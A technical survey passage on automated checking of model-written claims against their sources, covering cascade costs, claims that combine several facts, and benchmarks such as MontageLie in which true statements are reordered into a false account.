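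VeriTrail narrows its search less when the evidence does not support the claim. The model may have missed a relevant sentence, so the next round examines the inputs of every text from the current round, including those that supplied no evidence. After a set number of consecutive rounds without enough support, *q*, VeriTrail stops and labels the claim unsupported. In the blog post's example, the claim is that problems with repairing electric-car batteries contribute to slow car sales in China. The intermediate answers included only the weaker statement that such problems might contribute to slow sales, with no mention of China. With *q* set to 2, VeriTrail examines one more layer, again finds too little support and stops before it reaches the source.

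The choice of *q* affects accuracy as well as cost. These are the results with GPT-4o, in percent:

| | Keep rate | Catch rate | Share of flags that were right | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels, *q* = 1 | 82.8 | 86.5 | 44.1 | 84.6 |
| Novels, *q* = 3 | 96.4 | 70.8 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| News, *q* = 1 | 76.2 | 89.8 | 55.1 | 83.0 |
| News, *q* = 3 | 96.7 | 55.9 | 84.5 | 76.3 |

Each extra round gives the model another chance to find support for a claim. The model then wrongly rejects fewer supported claims, but it also accepts more unsupported ones, and on the news claims the share of errors it catches falls by a third. Both settings had higher balanced accuracy than retrieval with the same model.

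The reduction in model calls depends on the early rounds. If the model picks a misleading sentence in the first round and judges the claim supported, VeriTrail drops the other branches, even though one of them may contain the real evidence. VeriTrail also can't reduce calls this way when a model wrote the text in one step, or when an editor has only the finished text and its source, because it has no intermediate layers to narrow.

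### Checking many facts in one call

A checker can instead send the source once, with all 120 facts in a numbered list, and ask for 120 verdicts. This takes about a hundredth of the tokens needed to read the source separately for each fact. GraphCheck, which also gives the model graphs of the claims and the source, checks a whole text in one call too. However, the model has to keep all the judgments apart. It may attach a verdict to the wrong number or skip a fact, though a program can detect a missing verdict. It may also become less careful towards the end of the list, which a program can't detect.

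Checking facts in smaller groups keeps most of the saving. Six calls with 20 facts each would use 62,400 tokens, about 5 percent of what 120 separate calls would use. If one call goes wrong, it affects at most 20 verdicts.

Another way to reduce the number of model calls is to extract the claims and judge them in a single call. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) was designed to replace VeriScore, an older system that checks answers against web searches. For a typical answer of 14 sentences, VeriScore makes 14 calls to extract claims, 23 searches and 23 calls to judge the claims, which takes about 100 seconds. VeriFastScore uses the answer's own sentences as search queries, then gives a model the whole answer and about 4,000 tokens of search results. The model lists the claims and labels each one. Overall, VeriFastScore is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore.

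Rajendhran and colleagues had to train a model for this, using VeriScore's output as training data. GPT-4o, given only instructions and a few examples, left out 71 percent of the claims that VeriScore found, though newer models may do better. The trained model, a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, left out 15 percent and labeled another 18 percent differently from VeriScore. Some of these differences may be VeriScore's mistakes.

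The two systems' scores for whole answers still agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.80, and their average scores for each language model under test had a correlation of 0.94. Single-pass checking is therefore suitable for ranking models, but much less so for an editor looking for one wrong dose in a report, because about a third of the individual results differ from the slower system's. If the checking model doesn't list the claim about the dose, the editor sees no sign that anything is missing.

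*FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) extracts claims from several sentences at a time and judges them in a separate step. It used an average of 5,615 tokens per answer, compared with 22,848 for VeriScore and 49,622 for SAFE, another web-based checker. When people corrected its lists of claims, they left about 15 claims per answer unchanged, removed one and added two it had missed.

Part of FaStfact's saving comes from having the model that extracts a claim also label it from memory. If the label is definite and the model gives it a high enough probability, FaStfact skips the search for evidence. This shortcut would be a mistake when checking against a given source, because the checker would accept true claims that the source doesn't support. Extracting claims from several sentences at once does not have this problem.

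### Sending doubtful claims to a larger model

A *cascade* gives every claim to a cheap model first and passes only the doubtful ones to an expensive model. Its average cost per claim is

cost = cheap model's price + share passed on × expensive model's price

Do Rosario and Atef tested a cascade of Jev and Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, 45 from each of its eleven datasets. Jev gave each claim a probability *p* of being supported, and its confidence was the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. The cascade kept Jev's verdict when this confidence reached a threshold and used Astra's otherwise. To avoid overstating the cascade's performance, they chose the threshold on four-fifths of the claims, applied it to the remaining fifth, and repeated this for every fifth and for many random divisions.

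| | Balanced accuracy | Catch rate | Share passed on | Price per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 76.8% | none | $0.05 |
| Cascade | 74.1% | 80.8% | 30% | $2.92 |
| Astra alone | 73.8% | 85.9% | all | $8.93 |
| Perfect cascade | 82.9% | 87.9% | 20% | $1.60 |

Balanced accuracy here is an average over the eleven datasets, while the catch rate is calculated over all 198 unsupported claims pooled. The last row shows a cascade that could not be built in practice, one that forwards exactly the claims that Jev gets wrong.

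The first three rows are practically tied on balanced accuracy, since the differences between them are uncertain by about four or five points either way. The catch rates differ more, with Jev accepting 46 of the 198 unsupported claims and Astra accepting 28. The cascade costs a third as much as Astra but catches fewer errors, which matters to someone who mainly wants to stop them.

Using Jev's confidence to choose which claims to send on may not have helped much. When Do Rosario and Atef sent on a random 31 percent of the claims, balanced accuracy was 73.4 percent and the price was $2.81. Choosing the same share by confidence gave 74.0 percent, a difference too small to be meaningful with 495 claims. Jev was somewhat less confident when it was wrong, but not reliably so. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong verdict, Jev was more confident in the correct one about 72 percent of the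 time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Jev, the smaller model, misjudged 100 of the 495 claims. Even if it had passed exactly those claims to Astra, the larger model, most of the errors would have remained, because Astra misjudged 66 of them too. Astra would have corrected only the other 34. It also misjudged 41 claims that Jev had judged correctly.

A cascade's results also depend on how its threshold is chosen. Balanced accuracy rose to 75.8 percent and the price fell to $1.62 when Do Rosario and Atef chose the threshold on the same claims they used to score the cascade. Neither result held on claims they had not used to choose the threshold, so a cascade's reported savings are somewhat doubtful unless its threshold was fixed beforehand. Do Rosario and Atef work for a company that sells claim checking, and they published their predictions and code so that others can check the result.

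*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a study with a nearly identical title, reports a more favourable result on a different problem, judging pairs in a range of general tasks. With a threshold fixed in advance, its cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 on 1,610 new pairs, at 41 percent of the price. Jev alone came close to GPT-6 where the verdict could be read directly from the text, but fell behind where it had to be worked out, as in mathematics and logic. Many source checks only require reading the text, but checking a total that the document never adds up probably requires working it out.

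Shared mistakes limit cascades on other tasks as well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of decision models, describes tests in which models graded work against a rubric. On Jev's most confident mistakes, about 96 percent of the larger models' verdicts repeated the wrong answer. Even with the best possible thresholds, cascades gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. The survey also describes a cascade with a strict threshold that saved almost nothing, because the cheap judge was close to guessing and 92 to 100 percent of items were passed on.

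Hobbs and Hinson's GauntletScore is more cautious. It lets two cheap models settle a claim only when both accept it with high confidence. Hobbs and Hinson report that this settled 5,911 of the 29,320 claims in LLM-AggreFact's test set, and that 98.7 percent of those verdicts were right. The 74 errors were unsupported claims that both models accepted, about 1 percent of all the unsupported claims in the set. Because the rule is so strict, a slower and more expensive model still had to read the remaining claims, about four in five.

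A checking system can also leave out the expensive model. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares five decision models with OpenAI's gpt-6-sol on 9,852 samples. The decision models matched gpt-6-sol on some types of error at a small fraction of its cost, and cascades of only decision models improved accuracy further.

RAIM, which Onofri and Di Pietro published in September 2026, has no cascade and runs ten small models on every claim. Hobbs and Hinson describe them as open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, weights each model's answer and combines the ten into one probability. Onofri and Di Pietro fit the weights on labelled examples that are separate from the ones they score. RAIM also uses the models' answers to test whether all ten together will do better than the best one alone, since otherwise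 the other nine calls are wasted.

On eight benchmarks, RAIM cost about 1/64 as much as a leading large model, and its balanced accuracy was about 2.9 points lower. RAIM makes ten calls for each one the large model makes, so its average call costs about 1/640 as much.

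## Why claims that join several facts are hard to verify

Checking a claim against one chunk at a time is cheap, but some claims rest on two passages that no single chunk contains. Suppose an industry report has these two sentences, invented for illustration, forty pages apart:

> Oldine Chemicals has made the sealant Tarvex since 1998.

> Ravel completed its purchase of Oldine in March 2019.

A model's summary of a report includes the claim "The maker of Tarvex was bought by Ravel in 2019." The claim is correct, but a reader needs two sentences from the report to confirm it, one that names the maker of Tarvex and one that says Ravel bought that company in 2019.

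A *hop* is one stated relation between two things, such as a company and its product. Researchers often write a relation as a *triple*, in the form (thing, relation, thing). The claim about Tarvex depends on two triples:

(Oldine, makes, Tarvex)

(Ravel, bought in 2019, Oldine)

A claim that depends on several linked relations is *multihop*. Oldine links the two relations here, but the claim refers to it only as "the maker of Tarvex". To check the claim, a system has to find the maker's name in one place and then look for that name in another.

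### Two opposite failures

Suppose a checker compares the whole claim with each chunk of the report. No chunk mentions both Tarvex and the sale, so the chunk about Tarvex and the chunk about the sale both get low scores, perhaps 0.15 and 0.30. The program keeps the higher score, which is below the threshold, and flags a correct claim. This false alarm comes from taking the maximum, which never combines evidence from two chunks. A more accurate checker wouldn't prevent it, because neither chunk supports the claim on its own and both low scores are correct.

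Longer chunks help if the two facts are close together in the source. If the facts were placed at random among twenty chunks, they would land in the same chunk only 5 percent of the time. Related facts are usually closer together than random placement would put them, which may be why facts being split across chunks rarely causes errors on benchmarks. *MiniCheck* assumes that a single document is enough to support each claim. Its method could join several documents before checking, but none of the datasets in the paper required this.

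Another remedy is to check each claim against the source twice. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a system that first compares the claim with overlapping chunks of the source, then with the full text, using the first result as guidance. The second check can connect facts from distant passages. The system still needs the first because a model that processes the full text at once may miss a subtle contradiction.

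Other ways of combining the chunk scores don't solve the problem. *Provenance* (Sankararaman, Yasin et al., 2024) scored answers to HotpotQA, a set of multihop questions, against single sentences from the sources. A sound answer scored higher than a faulty one 81 percent of the time using the maximum sentence score, 25 percent using a weighted average and 23 percent using the minimum. Chance would give 50 percent.

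The maximum did oddly well, since one sentence shouldn't be enough for a multihop answer. Perhaps many of the answers didn't need the whole chain. The faulty answers also came from a different dataset than most of the sound ones, so differences in wording may have affected the scores. That could also explain why two methods did worse than chance.

Splitting the claim avoids the false alarm but can make the checker miss an error. A splitter might turn the Tarvex claim into two atomic facts, "Some company makes Tarvex" and "Ravel bought some company in 2019". Each has a supporting chunk, so the checker correctly accepts the claim. Now suppose the second sentence of the report is instead "Ravel completed its purchase of Dunmore Paints in March 2019", and the report doesn't mention a sale of Oldine. The claim is now unsupported, but both atomic facts still pass.

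The two facts together are weaker than the claim. Let A(x) mean that x makes Tarvex and B(x) that Ravel bought x in 2019:

the claim: there is an x with A(x) and B(x)

the two facts: there is an x with A(x), and there is a y with B(y)

The claim entails both facts, but they don't entail the claim, because x and y can be different companies. The table shows the result for each version of the report, assuming the checker makes no mistakes on individual comparisons.

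| | Ravel bought Oldine (claim supported) | Ravel bought Dunmore (claim unsupported) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole claim against each chunk | Rejects, wrongly | Rejects, correctly |
| Each atomic fact against each chunk | Accepts, correctly | Accepts, wrongly |
| Whole claim against the whole report | Accepts, correctly | Rejects, correctly |

Both pairwise methods give the same verdict whichever company Ravel bought. On an equal mix of such cases, each would have a balanced accuracy of 50 percent, the same as guessing.

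A better splitter would write "Oldine makes Tarvex" and "Ravel bought Oldine in 2019", which keeps the link between the two facts. But the claim doesn't name Oldine, so the splitter has to look up the maker in the source, doing part of the verification before the checker starts. If it picks the wrong company, the checker judges a different claim.

Keeping the name isn't always enough, because two people can have the same name. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, had language models write biographies from Wikipedia passages about people with common names. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. A swimmer named Dick Hanley was born in 1936, but the one who died in 1970 was a different Dick Hanley, known for American football. Wikipedia supports every atomic fact in the biography, so the biography has a FActScore of 100 percent even though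 it combines two people into one.

Chiang and Lee's corrected score, D-FActScore, requires all the facts about one apparent person to agree with the same Wikipedia page. It first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the page that best matches the group and checks the facts against that page alone:

D-FActScore = (number of facts supported by their group's page) / (number of facts)

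A biography of John Hemming that combined details of three men scored 100 percent on FActScore but 71 percent on D-FActScore. When people did the labelling, D-FActScore was 8 to 16 percent lower than FActScore for two open models. Both models are now old. Chiang and Lee also chose names shared by an average of 4.6 people each, so the problem would be rarer with ordinary names.

### Links that are hard to find or follow

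The link between two facts can also be implicit in the source. *MiniCheck* gives an example in which a summary sentence about an airline interview splits into four atomic facts: airlines argue that weather is beyond their control, they argue the same about labour problems, experts disagree about weather, and experts disagree about labour. A checker has to read several sentences together to see that the third fact is unsupported.

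The second speaker, Trippler, begins with "I believe those are in their control". On its own, this seems to support the third fact, because "those" could include weather. Trippler then adds "Weather, I understand", which makes weather an exception. Both remarks make sense only as a reply to the first speaker, who has just listed the airlines' excuses. A chunk that starts with Trippler's turn omits what "those" refers to, and one that ends after Trippler's first sentence omits the exception. Splitting the claim helps by isolating the faulty fact, but the checker still needs enough of the conversation to reject it.

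Pronouns and phrases such as "the company" cause the same problem in reports. If the sentence about the sale reads "Ravel bought it in March 2019" and the name Oldine is in the previous chunk, even a search for "Oldine" may not find the sale.

The passages in a longer chain are also harder to find. Suppose the report says that Tarvex came from a factory on Hale Road, and says elsewhere that Oldine owns the factory. The sentence about Oldine doesn't contain "Tarvex", "Ravel" or "2019", so a program that ranks chunks by similarity to the claim will probably put it too far down the list for the checker to receive it. The program could search again using names from the passages it has already found, going from Tarvex to Hale Road and from Hale Road to Oldine. Each extra search takes more computation and can go wrong.

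Small errors add up over the links of a chain, as they do over the facts in a split sentence. If the errors are independent, a system that checks each link with 95 percent accuracy gets all four links of a chain right 81 percent of the time. At 90 percent accuracy, this falls to 66 percent. Real errors are often related. For instance, a system that gets the maker of Tarvex wrong will also look for the wrong sale. With only two possible labels, a system can also misread a link and still give the right verdict by luck.

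*Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy by number of hops on HoVer, a set of claims that take two to four hops to verify. Guessing between the two labels would give 50 percent accuracy.

| Method | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, whole claim | 72.6% | 61.7% | 59.6% |
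| GPT-3.5, claim split and each part checked separately | 62.6% | 57.3% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained by Bu and colleagues | 73.4% | 63.2% | 60.9% |

Accuracy falls as the chains of facts get longer, and checking the parts separately is less accurate at every length. The difference is largest for two-hop claims, at 10 points. Bu and colleagues took the GPT-3.5 figures from tests with their original settings, so other differences between the methods may explain part of the gap. The models are also small or old.

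Some methods split a claim but keep the links between its facts. ProgramFC has a language model write a short program for each claim, which can use the answer from one step in the next. With Qwen3-8B, ProgramFC raised accuracy on four-hop claims from 48.3 to 59.5 percent. With GPT-3.5, it scored 52.6 percent, 7 points below checking the whole claim. Writing out every link can also introduce errors. When Bu and colleagues had Qwen3-14B, without additional training, list its evidence and each intermediate conclusion before answering, the model's accuracy on two-hop claims fell from 57.5 to 47.2 percent.

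### How common multihop claims are

How much these failures matter depends on how often models write multihop claims. In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) estimated this using claims from RAGTruth, for which six language models wrote summaries, answers to questions, and descriptions based on structured data. They took up to 500 source documents for each task and counted only supported claims, since an unsupported claim may have no chain in the source to count.

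GPT-4o first turns the source document into a graph of triples, then picks out the triples related to the claim. A program then counts the triples that connect to one another, and this count is the number of hops. If the triples form several separate groups, the program counts only the largest group.

Lei and colleagues did the same for D2C, a set of claims that GPT-4 wrote from pieces of human-written documents to train MiniCheck's models.

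| Hops | Descriptions from data | News summaries | Answers to questions | MiniCheck's D2C claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.6% | 42.7% | 51.1% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 32.1% | 36.6% | 32.9% | 22.6% |
| 3 | 17.3% | 15.2% | 10.9% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| 5 or more | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

In RAGTruth, 57 percent of the supported claims in descriptions and summaries had at least two hops, as did 49 percent of those in answers. In D2C, the share was 29 percent. Lei and colleagues concluded that small checkers were being trained on simpler claims than they would have to check in use, and built their own training data to include longer chains.

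The count depends on how finely GPT-4o divides the text, and Lei and colleagues found it hard to define the right level of detail. Triples that are too coarse lose information that follows a preposition or conjunction, while triples that are too fine add many unnecessary links to the graph. The graph may also lack the relation in the claim. For example, if a source lists a shop's opening days as Monday and Tuesday, GPT-4o may extract one triple for each day, but neither matches the claim that the shop opens two days a week.

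Hops in the graph also don't correspond to separate passages. "The trial enrolled 412 adults with high blood pressure" could count as two hops because it connects the trial to the adults and the adults to their condition, but a checker needs only one sentence to confirm it. D2C claims average 12 words, so they have less room for connected relations. The table therefore shows that model-written claims contain more linked relations than D2C claims, but not how many of them need evidence from distant passages.

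A different analysis suggests that the need to combine several sentences is uncommon. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdict on 30,400 claims from LLM-AggreFact. They kept the 24,100 explanations whose verdict matched the human label and sorted them by type of reasoning. Most relied on a passage that directly matched the claim. Far fewer combined several sentences, though about half did so for the benchmark's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles.

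That analysis probably understates the need to combine evidence, because discarding the claims that GPT-4o-mini got wrong would remove many of the harder ones. Rao and Callison-Burch also trained a small checker on the explanations and studied its mistakes on LLM-AggreFact. In 4.6 percent of all examples, it failed to combine information from several sentences. The only more common error, at 5.3 percent, was accepting a claim because its wording resembled the source. Failing to combine evidence therefore accounts for a good share of this checker's errors, even though few claims in the benchmark require it.

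### Deleting a sentence to test the link

A checker may reach the correct verdict without following the whole chain of facts if it accepts a claim after recognizing a few names. Lei and colleagues tested for this with WiCE, a set of Wikipedia sentences paired with the web pages they cite. Annotators had marked the smallest sets of sentences from those pages that were enough to support each claim, and some claims had several such sets.

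Lei and colleagues selected supported claims for which every set had more than one sentence. They then deleted sentences from the source so that each set lost one. A checker that uses the full chain should accept the claim with the intact source and reject it with the shortened one. Write D for the intact source, D′ for the shortened one, M for the checker's score and θ for its threshold. A pair counts as a success if

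M(D, c) ≥ θ and M(D′, c) < θ

The two measures are

connected accuracy = successes / all pairs

connected precision = successes / pairs in which M(D, c) ≥ θ

Connected precision leaves out the pairs in which the checker wrongly rejected the intact case. Dividing accuracy by precision therefore gives the share of intact cases that the checker accepted, shown in the last column of this table. The letters after each checker's name show which of three language models it builds on.

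| Checker | Connected accuracy | Connected precision | Intact cases accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 13.9% | 18.2% | 76% |
| MiniCheck-RBT | 24.4% | 34.3% | 71% |
| FactCG-RBT | 24.4% | 54.0% | 45% |
| MiniCheck-DBT | 26.5% | 37.8% | 70% |
| FactCG-DBT | 33.9% | 44.8% | 76% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 28.9% | 37.0% | 78% |
| FactCG-FT5 | 32.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

FactCG-RBT has by far the highest precision, but its accuracy is the same as MiniCheck-RBT's. Both succeeded on the same number of pairs, but FactCG-RBT accepted far fewer of the claims that the full source supports, rejecting more than half of them. Its precision is higher because it is stricter, which doesn't show that it follows chains of facts better.

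FactCG-RBT scores no better than a checker that answers "supported" at random 45 percent of the time. Such a checker would accept the intact case and reject the shortened one in 0.45 × 0.55, or about 25 percent, of pairs, and its precision would be 55 percent. FactCG-DBT does better than random answers, which at its acceptance rate of 76 percent would have an accuracy of 18 percent and a precision of 24 percent. It also beats MiniCheck-DBT on both measures while accepting more intact cases, so its results are better evidence than FactCG-RBT's that training on longer chains helps.

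The coin does well partly because its verdict changes at random, and the test counts some of those changes as successes. A useful control would be to delete a sentence the claim doesn't need and measure how often the verdict changes. Some shortened sources may still support the claim through sentences the annotators didn't mark, in which case accepting it would be correct. But this is unlikely to explain most of the failures. Even FactCG-DBT, after accepting a claim with its full source, accepted it again with the shortened source 55 percent of the time.

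### Current models and scattered evidence

Recent large models are much better at joining facts than these small checkers, but they still miss some false connections. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested large models on claims whose most prominent part is true but which combine the facts incorrectly. In the blood-pressure trial, one such claim would be "The 40 mg dose lowered systolic pressure by 14 mmHg, more than three times the effect of the 10 mg dose." The 14 mmHg figure is correct, but the 10 mg dose lowered pressure by 6 mmHg, so the ratio is only about 2.3.

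To make these claims, GPT-5-mini built a small graph from each source, with directly stated facts at the bottom and conclusions drawn from them above. It then made one conclusion false without changing the facts. People removed claims that were ambiguous or happened to be true, which left about 200 for each of three kinds of source. The table gives results for clinical trial reports. "Ordinary errors" are false claims from an existing benchmark, most of which change one obvious detail.

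| Model | Keep rate | Catch rate, ordinary errors | Catch rate, errors of combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 91.6% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.7% | 91.1% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1% | 86.6% | 73.9% |

Every model caught fewer errors in how facts were combined. On charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash's detection rate fell further, from 87.3 to 60.6 percent. GPT-5.4's rate fell only 5 points on trial reports and 2 on scientific tables, where the sampling error is about 3 points, so the effect on it is modest. The models that caught the most errors also rejected the most true claims, so part of their success comes from rejecting more claims overall.

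Liu and colleagues then gave the models a list of the relevant facts, each stated separately, but this brought no consistent improvement. Adding statements about how those facts relate did help, and adding the final conclusions brought catch rates close to the maximum for trial reports and tables. This is a problem for systems that retrieve evidence as a list of atomic facts, because such a list leaves out the connections the models needed.

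Gemini 3.0 Flash caught more false claims when given stricter instructions, including one to list every part of a claim and check each in turn, but it also rejected more true claims, which mostly offset the gain. Training Qwen3-8B on claims that join several facts also made it reject more claims overall, without improving its reasoning.

A model can answer a question from memory even when the text lacks a fact needed to support the answer. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, had three current models answer multihop questions and then deleted one needed piece of evidence at a time. Their main measure is the share of deletions that made a model fail a question it had answered correctly with the full text, which is close to Lei and colleagues' connected precision. On three standard benchmarks it averaged only 17 to 27 percent, so the models usually still gave the right answer. As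 a control, which the WiCE test lacks, they also deleted background text of similar length, and this barely changed accuracy.

The models may have used other clues in the text to get the answer, or drawn it from their training data. That is harmless in a quiz, where only the answer matters, but not in a checker, which has to determine whether the source documents support the whole claim.

Tao and colleagues rebuilt the questions with invented names and added complete false trails. In one example, Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, which is in the Harbor Museum, while a nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is in the West Museum. A model that looks only for a relative, a manuscript and a museum can choose either one. On 790 questions rebuilt from one of the benchmarks, the models lost 94 percent of their correct answers when needed evidence was deleted, compared with 27 percent before the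 rebuild. With the full text, they still answered 69 to 84 percent correctly. About two-thirds of their wrong answers were the end of a false trail, the same mistake as confusing Oldine with Dunmore.

Models have become much better at avoiding these trails in short texts. On 73 questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 71 percent on the original versions to 16 percent on the rebuilt ones, while the average for the three current models fell only from 95 to 83 percent.

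Long documents remain harder. Tao and colleagues also hid such chains in texts of 11,000 to 575,000 tokens and tested 16 models on 216 questions. Claude Opus 5 answered 83 percent correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol 65 percent and Kimi K3 55 percent, while the other 13 models scored between 26 and 53 percent. Few real reports contain a complete false trail for every link, so the models would probably score higher on ordinary documents. The models also had to find the answer themselves, whereas a checker already has a proposed answer and only needs to confirm or reject it.

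In *WildTrace*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on evidence that was already scattered through real documents. They wrote 481 questions about 214 incident reports and literary works, rejecting candidate questions that a model could answer without the document or from a single clue. Graders gave partial credit for each required fact and connection. The best of 18 systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro, earned 75 percent of the credit, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 73 percent and GPT-5.5 with 71 percent. Scores generally fell as documents got longer, but gradually.

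Scores also depended on how the facts were connected. On average, the systems scored 70 percent when several clues pointed to one person or event, 61 percent on comparisons, and about 54 percent both on chains like the Tarvex claim and on questions about causes or the order of events. They scored lowest, at 49 percent, on questions about what would have happened under different circumstances. Some systems couldn't take in the longest documents and got no credit for them, which lowers all these averages.

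One question about a text of about 950,000 tokens requires comparing two episodes in which missing letters make an innocent person look guilty. Jack Tanerton's aunt burned the letters that would have explained his departure, so he seems to have disobeyed his family. Mamie Lee seems to have lied about being married, until her husband returns with the certificate. The clues about Jack come about 9 percent of the way through the text, and those about Mamie come after 80 percent.

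Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the two explanations separate and received 97 percent of the credit. Qwen3.7-Plus merged them into one general misunderstanding and received 37 percent. If a summary merged them in the same way, a checker that looked for the people, the letters and the marriage separately would still find support for each.

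## Texts whose statements are true but whose account is false

A summary can get every claim right and still give a false account, because readers infer a lot from the order in which it presents events. Suppose an accident report, invented for illustration, describes four events in this order:

> 1. An inspector found a crack in a valve.
> 2. The company postponed maintenance on the valve.
> 3. The valve burst.
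> 4. The plant manager resigned.

A model's summary of the report reads:

> The plant manager resigned. The company postponed maintenance on a valve. The valve burst. An inspector found a crack in it.

According to the report, the company knew about the crack and put off the work anyway. The report supports each of the summary's four sentences, but together they suggest that the manager's departure disrupted maintenance and that nobody knew about the crack until after the valve burst.

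A checker that judges each sentence separately can't tell these accounts apart. Suppose the four events score 0.96, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.93 against the report. They get the same scores in any order, so both accounts have a mean of 0.95 and a minimum of 0.93. A better model wouldn't help, because the high scores are correct. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) still uses FActScore, now with GPT-5.4 splitting the text and judging the facts, but the newer model doesn't fix this weakness.

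*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) defines a *discourse link error* as a wrong connection between statements, such as a wrong time order or cause. In the paper's example, a summary says that scientists making the Ebola vaccine had to complete human trials and "then" sequence the virus's DNA, which reverses the actual order. A checker could catch this error by reading the whole sentence because the word "then" states the order, but the valve summary has no such word.

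### The MontageLie benchmark

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a benchmark of false accounts made of true statements. They called it MontageLie, after montage, the film technique of rearranging scenes to create a new meaning. It has 1,303 items, 666 from transcripts of television series and 637 from books. Each item starts with a source and a correct summary, which average about 4,200 and 260 words respectively.

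GPT-4o-mini first lists the summary's events in chronological order, and a program shuffles them. The model then writes a false account from the shuffled list. The prompts give it one event at a time and state that this event happened after everything written so far. When Zheng and colleagues gave it the whole list at once, it often failed to keep the shuffled order.

The amount of shuffling depends on the number of *inversions*, which are pairs of events in the wrong relative order. A list of n events has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so

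shuffle degree = inversions / (n(n − 1)/2)

The valve summary gives the events in the order 4, 2, 3, 1. Of the six pairs of events, only 2 and 3 are in the right order. The other five pairs are inversions, so the shuffle degree is 5/6, or 0.83.

Each item has four false accounts, one at each difficulty level. Zheng and colleagues call a degree of shuffling of 0.80 to 0.90 "easy", 0.55 to 0.65 "medium", 0.30 to 0.40 "hard" and 0.05 to 0.15 "extreme". The least shuffled accounts are the hardest to catch because they stay closest to the true one. With five events, an extreme account swaps just one neighbouring pair.

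The shuffle degree doesn't measure how misleading the shuffled text is. If the valve summary swapped only events 1 and 2, the degree would be 0.17, but the company would appear to have postponed maintenance before anyone knew about the crack. Swapping two unrelated events would give the same degree and might not mislead anyone.

A true account can also present events out of order if it makes the real order clear, as in "The manager resigned after a valve burst." MontageLie therefore includes a rewritten version of every text, true or false, that keeps the meaning but changes the style of narration, for example by adding a flashback. A checker can't do well on these versions just by comparing their sentence order with the source's.

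Two annotators reviewed the false accounts for 50 items, with only one of them judging each item. At every level, they judged that at least 96 percent had a different meaning from the correct summary and at least 98 percent kept the individual events intact. Most of the false accounts therefore seem to be what Zheng and colleagues intended, though the sample is small.

### How well checkers detect a false order

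The results are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a checker scores a randomly chosen true text higher than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect checker gets 100 percent, and guessing gets 50. For example, suppose two true texts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.6. Of the four possible pairs, the true text scores higher in two, lower in one and the same in one, so the AUC is 2.5/4, or 62.5 percent. Unlike balanced accuracy, AUC doesn't depend on a threshold.

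The first three checkers in this table are language models that read the whole source and the whole text. ROUGE-1 is an old measure that counts the words two texts share.

| Checker | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.8 | 65.8 | 63.1 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.1 | 60.9 | 58.4 | 54.4 | 58.7 |
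| AlignScore | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| SummaC, trained | 56.5 | 56.0 | 55.2 | 55.7 | 55.9 |
| ROUGE-1 | 53.9 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 54.1 | 54.0 |
| FActScore | 50.9 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 50.5 |

FActScore performs no better than chance, as expected from the valve example. It uses GPT-4o-mini to judge the facts, and the same model scores almost 14 points higher when it reads the whole text, because splitting the text removes the information the model needs.

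AlignScore and SummaC do slightly better than chance, although they also judge sentences separately. They probably detect differences in wording, since GPT-4o-mini wrote the false accounts and people wrote most or all of the true ones. A checker that detects order should do worse as the shuffling gets subtler. GPT-4o-mini's AUC falls by 10 points from the easy level to the extreme one, but AlignScore's barely changes. ROUGE-1, which ignores word order, also scores about 54 at every level. The same differences in wording may add a few points to the language models' scores.

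These are small or old models, and there appear to be no published MontageLie results for newer ones. The closest evidence comes from *LongNovel* (2026), which tests whether models can find errors in summaries of works of fiction roughly 16,000 to 100,000 tokens long. Half of its 600 test summaries contain errors, of eight types. In just over half of the faulty summaries, a person wrote the summary and a language model planted the errors. The others contain errors that models made unprompted.

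GPT-5.2-chat found 83 percent of the wrong numbers but only 36 percent of the errors of order. Errors of order and cause tended to be the hardest for all the models. GPT-5.2-chat did much better on whole summaries, with a balanced accuracy of 74 to 81 percent depending on the length of the source, because a summary can contain several errors and a model needs to find only one to flag it. Unreliable labels probably don't explain the weak result on order, since two annotators agreed closely on these errors (Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

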